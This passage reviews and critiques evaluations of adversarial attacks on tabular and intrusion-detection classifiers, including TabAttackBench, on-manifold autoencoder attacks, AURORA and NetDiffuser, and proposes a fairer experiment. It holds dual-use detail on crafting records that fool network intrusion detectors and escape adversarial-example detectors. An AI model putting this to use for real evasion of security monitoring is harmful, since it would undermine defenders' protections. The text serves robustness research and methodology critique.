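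FGSM, PGD and BIM were generally the most effective attacks, and on numeric tables single-step FGSM often did about as well as the other two. Carlini and Wagner's attack was sometimes barely more effective than the noise. The success rates need careful interpretation because the printed formula counts every altered record that the model gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression was 63.7% accurate on the Higgs table, so by this formula an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 36%.

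The attack's settings also mattered. Against one network on a physics dataset, BIM's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as its budget grew. The drop disappeared when BIM used smaller steps and twice as many of them.

To compare realism, He and colleagues fixed the L-infinity budget of FGSM, PGD and BIM at 0.3, with numeric columns scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the range of outlier rates across the four models:

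| Table | FGSM, PGD and BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | About 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity prices | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

Part of this gap comes from the set-up. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that works, while FGSM uses its whole budget even on records where a much smaller change would have flipped the prediction. A fairer test would find the smallest budget at which FGSM flips the prediction for each record and measure the outlier rate there.

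The outlier measure is flawed because, as printed, it is the Mahalanobis length of the change from the original record, whereas the threshold is meant for the altered record's distance from the centre of the data. He and colleagues had defined the measure the same way in their earlier study of imperceptibility. For a single feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% threshold is 1.96. Moving a record from 3 to 0, the most ordinary value, therefore counts as creating an outlier, while moving one from 1.5 to 3 does not, even though only about one value in 700 is that high.

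*TabAttackBench* also combines four measures into one imperceptibility score: L2 distance, the share of features changed, the outlier rate, and sensitivity, which adds up the changes, measured in standard deviations. The score is the harmonic mean of the four after a logarithmic rescaling, and lower is better. *TabAttackBench* uses the harmonic mean so that a poor result on any one measure will show. But a harmonic mean is pulled towards the smallest of the values being averaged, and small values are good here, so one good result can hide poor results on the other measures.

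Suppose an attack changes every feature and makes every record an outlier, with an L2 distance of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.03. Its score is 0.10. These figures are close to what the benchmark reports for FGSM on Higgs. A second attack changes half of the features and makes 20% of records outliers, with an L2 distance of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.2. Its score is 0.23, so it counts as easier to notice than the first.

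The sensitivity figures are doubtful too. A column that runs from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so under the printed formula, sensitivity must be at least twice the L2 distance. On Higgs, an L2 distance of 0.19 or more would mean a sensitivity of at least 0.38, but the reported sensitivities never exceed 0.03.

DeepFool had the best balance of success and imperceptibility by the combined score. The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack fell into two groups, one successful and one not, and both scored as imperceptible. In two cases against logistic regression, the attack changed no features. An unchanged record is perfectly realistic, so measures of realism mean little unless they cover only successful attacks.

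### Searching among plausible records

He, Stevens and colleagues devised an attack that works in the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder. It encodes a record, then looks for the smallest shift in the code that makes the decoded record fool the model. Because the decoder was trained on real records, its output should tend to resemble them. Researchers call this an on-manifold attack, the manifold being the region where real records lie.

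He, Stevens and colleagues tested it on six tables and three models, mostly with 500 records per table. Besides the success rate, they report an in-distribution success rate, which is the success rate multiplied by the share of altered records that are not outliers. With a simple neural network as the target, the results were:

| Table | FGSM, success | FGSM, in-distribution | On-manifold, success | On-manifold, in-distribution |
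|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 94.6% | 0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| Forest cover | 92.4% | 0% | 88.7% | 56.7% |
| Census incomes | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Electricity prices | 59.6% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 77.0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The attack does badly on German Credit because the autoencoder reproduces that small table poorly. Its error rate is about 26%, so encoding and decoding a record would change nearly three of the 11 categorical features even without an attack.

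On the other five tables, the on-manifold attack looks clearly better, but the test is biased towards it. He, Stevens and colleagues identify outliers by Mahalanobis distance in the representation of the same autoencoder that the attack uses. The attack limits the size of its shift in that representation, while FGSM does not. For the on-manifold attack, the formula also uses the shifted code instead of the decoded record, so it misses errors introduced by the decoder. A separate detector trained on the original columns would provide a better test. The threshold is also far too lenient, as discussed earlier.

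Multiplying the two rates also assumes that success and realism are unrelated. If 50 of 100 altered records fool the model and 50 are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0%, if all the successes are outliers, to 50%, if none are. A tester can avoid this assumption by counting the records that both fool the model and pass the detector.

### Constrained and unconstrained attacks

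Silva and colleagues try to discount unrealistic records when they calculate the success rate. Their open-source tool, AURORA, measures how far each altered record is from the original by combining the scaled change in numeric features with the number of one-hot columns that differ. Records whose distance exceeds a threshold count for less.

They tested one CatBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on 1,000 network flows with two numeric and two categorical features. Each image attack ran once in its original, unconstrained form and once with the repair step described earlier. The untargeted results show what the discount adds:

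| Attack | Distance | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, unconstrained | 147.22 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary attack, constrained | 2.0 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |

A fifth method, zeroth-order optimisation, changed no predictions in either form.

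AURORA then turns the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Based on the strongest attack for each goal, the model scored 13 with the methods suited to tables and 73 with the unconstrained ones. AURORA classes a score of 73 as "robust", so a tester who relied on the unconstrained attacks would have approved a model that A2PM fools almost nine times out of ten. Discounting impossible records stops them from making a model look weak, but it doesn't find the realistic records that the attacks missed.

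The score with suitable attacks rises from 13 to 65 when averaged over all the methods. Leaving out the method that never succeeded would lower the average to the mid-fifties. Adding attacks that don't work to a tool that averages this way would make every model look more robust.

The discount is also cruder than it seems. The distance is a median over the altered records, and the printed results match a single discount for each attack. An attack could therefore produce impossible values in 49% of its records without being penalized. The threshold also lets every categorical feature change without penalty, and the distance of 4.0 for constrained HopSkipJump suggests that both categories changed in a typical record. Those categories, the protocol and the connection state, depend on each other. A UDP flow that ended in a reset would pass the check, although only TCP has resets. Silva and colleagues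 leave rules between features to future work.

### Evidence from human judges

Plausibility depends partly on what a knowledgeable person would believe, but the three comparisons above use only calculated measures. Itzhakev and colleagues describe earlier work in which domain experts checked a few features important to the model for signs of manipulation. They object that this is subjective and slow, since someone has to assess every record, and that a change to a few features can clash with others the expert never checks. In their own study, an expert decided which features an attacker could change, but they used detectors to assess the results.

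Their objections are reasonable for thousands of records but weaker for a sample. A tester could show experts 100 pairs of records, one genuine and one altered, and ask which was altered. Someone who guesses will get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the changes are visible. The genuine record in each pair should not be the original version of the altered one, because almost any change is obvious when the two versions are side by side. A loan officer sees only the form that the applicant handed in.

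### Measures that favour one attack

The on-manifold attack did well on a measure taken from its own autoencoder, and selecting features by correlation can produce the same kind of circular result. Suppose an attack adds independent random noise to a feature, with the same standard deviation as the feature itself. All of that feature's correlations then shrink by about 29%. A correlation of 0.9 falls by 0.26, while a correlation of 0.05 falls by only 0.015. An attack that picks features with low pairwise correlations will therefore change the correlation matrix very little, whatever it does to the individual records.

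In the earlier example of ten independent debts and their total, random changes of this size to the total would lower its correlation with each debt from 0.32 by 0.09 and leave the other 45 correlations unchanged, for an average change of 0.017. The altered table would look almost perfect by that measure, even though practically every record in it would break the rule that the debts add up to the total.

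NetDiffuser selects its features by pairwise correlation, so a small change in the correlation matrix would be weak evidence that its records are realistic. The distances it reports between distributions are a separate kind of evidence. A fair comparison of attacks needs at least one measure that none of them used to select features or guide the search.

One option is to train a new classifier to tell altered records from genuine ones and test it on records it has not seen. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no usable difference. The tester has to choose the genuine records by the same criteria as the attacked ones. For example, if the attack used only records the target model had classified correctly, but the genuine set included records the model had misclassified, the classifier could separate the two groups without detecting any alteration.

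## Testing whether grouping itself helps

NetDiffuser selects weakly coupled features by clustering and passes each record through a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from data. The attack adds noise to a real record and then removes it step by step, shifting the selected features towards values that cause a wrong prediction as it does so.

Kumar and colleagues compared this combination with attacks that use neither idea, so their results can show whether the combination works, but not how much of the effect comes from grouping.

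### The published comparison

Kumar and colleagues trained four neural networks on each of their three datasets, UNSW-NB15, CICIDS2017 and CICDDoS2019. Two of the networks were fully connected, with one and five hidden layers, and two were convolutional, with two and three layers. The researchers attacked each network with FGSM, PGD and ACG, a gradient attack based on the conjugate gradient method. They ran each attack once in its ordinary form and once inside NetDiffuser, which gives 36 pairs of results.

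They also tested two detectors of adversarial examples. One, from *MANDA* by Wang, Chen and colleagues, flags a record if the classifier's label disagrees with the class of the genuine records around it, or if a little random noise changes the classifier's output. The other, Artifact, was originally for images. It looks for records that are unusual in the network's last hidden layer or that make the network's output uncertain.

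The AUC measures detection as the probability that the detector scores a random altered record higher than a random genuine one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For the one-layer network on UNSW-NB15, the results under FGSM were:

| Measure | Plain FGSM | NetDiffuser with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 89.12% | 89.12% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 16.43% | 65.71% |
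| MANDA's AUC | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| Artifact's AUC | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| Wasserstein distance from the genuine records | 0.152 | 0.019 |
| Squared MMD | 0.490 | 0.004 |

NetDiffuser's records were harder to detect and closer to the genuine data, but they fooled the network far less often. MANDA's AUC was lower for NetDiffuser in 35 of the 36 pairs. The exception was FGSM against the two-layer convolutional network on CICDDoS2019, where the AUC rose from 0.9976 to 0.9988.

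The fall in MANDA's AUC ranged from 0.02 to 0.267, although the abstract gives 0.267 as the minimum. Against the same convolutional network, the Wasserstein distance was 0.037 for plain PGD and 0.103 for the NetDiffuser version. Kumar and colleagues describe the plain attack's distance in such cases as "slightly lower", but here it was just over a third of NetDiffuser's.

### Success measured after filtering

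Kumar and colleagues report higher success rates for NetDiffuser because they measure success after MANDA has filtered the records:

success = (accuracy before the attack − accuracy after filtering) / accuracy before the attack

Wang and colleagues, who built MANDA, instead use the accuracy after the attack, with no filtering. This choice reverses the ranking in all 36 pairs, with NetDiffuser's success rate higher than the plain attack's after filtering and lower before it. The table shows two of these pairs, both with FGSM.

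| | UNSW-NB15, one layer: plain | UNSW-NB15, one layer: NetDiffuser | CICDDoS2019, five layers: plain | CICDDoS2019, five layers: NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 16.43% | 65.71% | 66.04% | 97.39% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 62.23% | 46.84% | 94.25% | 64.37% |
| Success, after filtering | 30.2% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 35.5% |
| Success, before filtering | 81.6% | 26.3% | 33.8% | 2.4% |

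The abstract reports a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher, which matches the CICDDoS2019 pair. But the five-layer network was still 97.39% accurate on NetDiffuser's records. Most of the drop in accuracy appeared only when the detector removed records.

Suppose the attack altered 1,000 records, of which the network got 974 right and 26 wrong. Kumar and colleagues say that only the records left after filtering reach the network. If accuracy on those is 64.37%, at most 73 records can have passed, 47 of them right and 26 wrong. MANDA must then have detected and removed at least 927 altered records, nearly all of which the network would have classified correctly. The formula nevertheless counts these removals as the attacker's success.

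If both figures come from the same records, an AUC of 0.785 means that any threshold that flags 927 out of 1,000 altered records must also flag at least 15% of genuine ones. These false alarms would be a serious problem for the defender, but they would be caused by the detector's threshold, not by the network misclassifying records.

The figures would have a different explanation if Kumar and colleagues had counted every removed record as an error. MANDA would then have removed about a third of the records, all of them correctly classified, and the loss would still come from the detector. Filtering lowered accuracy in 29 of the 36 NetDiffuser results, but raised it for every plain attack.

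### Counting records that fool the model and pass the detector

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a sounder definition. A defence fails on a record if it misclassifies or rejects the original, or if some allowed perturbation is neither rejected nor classified correctly. A detector therefore can't score well by rejecting everything. Because the definition covers the worst allowed perturbation, the failure rate under any single attack is a lower bound on the risk.

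To apply this to one attack, a tester counts the altered records that the model misclassifies and the filter accepts. The published accuracies don't give that number, but they limit it. It can't exceed the number misclassified before filtering, and the number of correctly classified records that pass the filter can't exceed the number correctly classified before it.

| Pair | Plain FGSM | NetDiffuser with FGSM |
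|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, one layer | At most 10.0% | At most 34.3% |
| CICDDoS2019, five layers | At most 4.0% | At most 2.6% |

These shares are of all altered records, and they assume that the accuracy after filtering was measured only on altered records. On UNSW-NB15, NetDiffuser may well be the better attack. If MANDA let half of NetDiffuser's records through, about 27% of all NetDiffuser's records would fool the network and escape detection, well above FGSM's maximum. On CICDDoS2019, the published success rate of 35.5% corresponds to at most 2.6% of all altered records, and it is unknown which attack is better.

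Kumar and colleagues argue that the smaller fall in accuracy before filtering is an advantage because a sudden collapse would alert operators. But operators usually don't have the correct labels, so they can't measure accuracy directly. An attacker who wanted a moderate fall could also use plain FGSM on fewer records. Altering 32% of the UNSW-NB15 records would lower the one-layer network's accuracy to the same 65.71%.

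The same calculation gives a fairer comparison of realism. If FGSM altered only a random 32% of the records, its Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.049 and its squared MMD to 0.051. NetDiffuser's values are lower, at 0.019 and 0.004, so its advantage on these measures does not come only from fooling the network less often. That advantage may still come entirely from the diffusion model, which learns to produce records that resemble the data whichever features the attack selects.

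### Detection scores and failed attacks

MANDA's AUC can also fall because an attack fails more often. If the network still gives an altered record its original label, that label usually matches the labels of the surrounding records, so MANDA is less likely to flag the record.

Suppose MANDA ranked every misclassified record above every genuine one and couldn't distinguish the other altered records from genuine ones. Its AUC would then be 0.5 plus half the share of altered records that were misclassified. For the one-layer network on UNSW-NB15, that gives 0.918 for FGSM and 0.671 for NetDiffuser. The published values are 0.918 and 0.758, so the network's lower error rate under NetDiffuser could alone account for the whole fall in AUC. The assumption fails for plain FGSM on CICDDoS2019 with five layers, where it predicts 0.67 but the published AUC is 0.991. There, MANDA must also have flagged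 many altered records that the network still classified correctly.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only successful adversarial examples and an equal number of genuine records. Kumar and colleagues do not state whether their AUC includes failed attacks.

Artifact's AUC of 0.502 is harder to explain this way. Even if the failed attacks looked exactly like genuine records, the AUC for the successful ones would be only about 0.51. This is the best evidence in the study that NetDiffuser's successful records can escape a detector. However, both detectors learn their final decision rule from adversarial examples, and Kumar and colleagues do not say which attack produced them. A detector trained only on plain FGSM records could miss NetDiffuser's records simply because they look different from FGSM's.

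Implementation also affects the results. Under FGSM on CICIDS2017, Wang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.964 for MANDA and 0.922 for Artifact, while Kumar and colleagues found 0.890 and 0.990 with the one-layer network. The 0.07 difference for MANDA is more than twice the 0.03 by which NetDiffuser lowered its AUC on that dataset. The studies used different classifiers, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that preprocessing and implementation also affect the ranking.

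### What the denoising step changes

The count of 16 perturbed features out of 39 in UNSW-NB15 includes only those the attack changes directly. The other 23 can change too, because the printed algorithm adds noise to every column, uses the diffusion model to generate a complete new record, and never restores those 23 features to their original values.

The other features can therefore change too, including any that a real attacker could not control. The denoiser may also adjust coupled features to fit the ones the attack has changed. If so, some of NetDiffuser's realism comes from moving dependent features together, whereas grouping is meant to avoid changing them. Denoising also does not guarantee that exact formulas still hold. Kumar and colleagues inspected some records by hand for abnormal values but do not report a count of broken rules.

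Denoising can also defend against the attack. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024) add noise to incoming records and remove it again before classification, testing the method on UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. In their main experiment, FGSM with a budget of 0.03 reduced a network's accuracy from 86% to 2%. Adding noise to the altered records over 44 steps and removing it over another 44 brought accuracy back up to 78%.

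This could explain why NetDiffuser fools the networks less often than the plain attacks, even if grouping contributes nothing. The two cases differ, though, because NetDiffuser renews its perturbation between denoising steps and Kumar and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 for plain FGSM.

The same 44 steps also lowered accuracy on unaltered records from 86% to 80%, and with much more noise the network did no better than chance. Some of NetDiffuser's apparent successes may therefore be errors that the noise would have caused without an attack.

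Heavy noise can also change a record's correct label. Wang and colleagues do not count a malicious record that has moved into the benign class as a successful adversarial example. MANDA would tend to accept such a record because the classifier's label matches that of the surrounding records. An evaluation that keeps the original label would then count the record as an attack that fooled the network and escaped detection.

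### An experiment that would isolate grouping

A tester can separate the two ideas by running the same attack on four sets of features, each with and without diffusion:

| Features the attack may push | Number in UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|
| Weakly coupled | All 16 |
| Strongly coupled | 16 of the other 23 |
| Random | 16 of all 39, drawn repeatedly |
| All | 39 |

The first three sets have the same size because an attack that may change more features can make a larger total change to the input. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the largest possible L2 change is 1.2 for 16 features and 1.87 for 39. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained networks on between 12 and 123 features of CICIDS2018 and attacked them with the same budgets. From 30 features upwards, attacks succeeded more often as the number of features grew.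 elShehaby and Matrawy retrained the network for each number of features, so the result does not directly measure the effect of changing fewer features in one model, but it is a good reason to match the sizes.

The diffusion runs need two versions. One lets the denoiser change every feature, as NetDiffuser does. The other restores the features outside the chosen set to their original values at the end, then tests the record on the model again, since restoring them may undo the attack. Without the second version, all the diffusion runs would change nearly every feature, and the four sets would differ only in which features the attack directly targets.

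Two controls are also necessary. The first passes records through the diffusion model with no attack, to show how many errors the noise causes. The second replaces the attack with random changes of the same size, as Nassiri and colleagues did. On CICIDS2017, their attack's largest lead over random changes was 38 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5, at a budget of 0.2, and 38.5 points for XGBoost, at a budget of 0.3. Testing at only one budget could therefore miss the attack's largest lead.

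Every run should use the same original records, all of which the model classified correctly. The tester then makes two comparisons:

1. At equal budget, compare the share of records that fool the model and pass the detector. For the diffusion runs, the budget has to limit the final record's distance from the original, because the limit on each push does not cover the changes made by the denoiser.
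2. At equal success, raise each run's budget until it fools the model on, say, half of the records, and compare how many of those successes the detector flags. This prevents a set from looking stealthy merely because it contains features the model ignores.

The detectors should either be trained only on genuine records or be retrained for each run, and their thresholds should flag the same share of genuine records every time. A separate check should count broken rules and records whose correct label may have changed.

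Random sets show how much of a difference could be luck. By luck alone, the weakly coupled set would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving a better result than all 19 random sets of the same size. Adding one strongly coupled set and the set of all features makes 22 sets, or 44 runs if each set is tested with and without diffusion. Kumar and colleagues needed about half a minute to generate 2,000 records with NetDiffuser's FGSM version and 50 minutes to check 2,000 with MANDA. At that speed, checking 2,000 records per run with MANDA would take about 37 hours for the 44 runs on one network, not counting the controls and the second diffusion version.

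| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Weakly coupled features do better than random and strongly coupled ones, with and without diffusion | Grouping helps |
| They do better only without diffusion | Grouping helps a plain attack, but denoising makes it unnecessary |
| They do better only with diffusion | Grouping helps only in combination with denoising |
| They do no better than random sets | Any gain over changing all features comes from changing fewer of them |
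| Strongly coupled features do best with diffusion | The denoiser may be keeping them consistent, so avoiding them is a handicap |
| Diffusion without an attack causes nearly as many errors | Most of the apparent success comes from the noise |

A result in favour of grouping would be stronger evidence if it held on several datasets, since datasets differ in how much of the model's score depends on weakly coupled features. It should also hold for a detector that does not use pairwise correlations.

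### Partial tests in other studies

He and colleagues, in their study of on-manifold attacks, ran one of the missing comparisons with a different generative model. They applied PGD to the original features and then to the compressed representation of a variational autoencoder, with no grouping in either case. Against a simple neural network, the results were:

| Table | Success, plain PGD | Success, with autoencoder | Outliers, plain PGD | Outliers, with autoencoder |
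|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 96.8% | 93.0% | 100% | 77.4% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% | 85.1% | 100% | 46.3% |
| German Credit | 89.5% | 18.1% | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Census incomes | 95.8% | 59.2% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 85.4% | 66.0% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 9.3% |

On the first three tables, the generative model reduced the outlier rate without grouping, but the attacks also succeeded less often. NetDiffuser's results show the same pattern. On the other three tables, the outlier rate did not fall. The comparison is imperfect because the outlier test is biased, as described earlier, and because the budget means something different in the compressed representation. Even so, the comparison makes diffusion a plausible explanation for much of NetDiffuser's advantage.

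Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their attack on an intrusion detector by removing or replacing its starting point, its choice of candidate examples and its final optimisation. At budgets below 0.06, every version performed about the same. At larger budgets, the full attack was best, though changing only the starting point or the choice of candidates made little difference. They did not vary feature grouping, but their experiment shows that a combined method can work better than its separate parts suggest. The grouping test therefore needs to include every set both with and without diffusion.

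A later survey, *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), describes attacks that combine denoising with PGD but does not test them. No published study appears to have compared sets of weakly coupled features with random sets of the same size.
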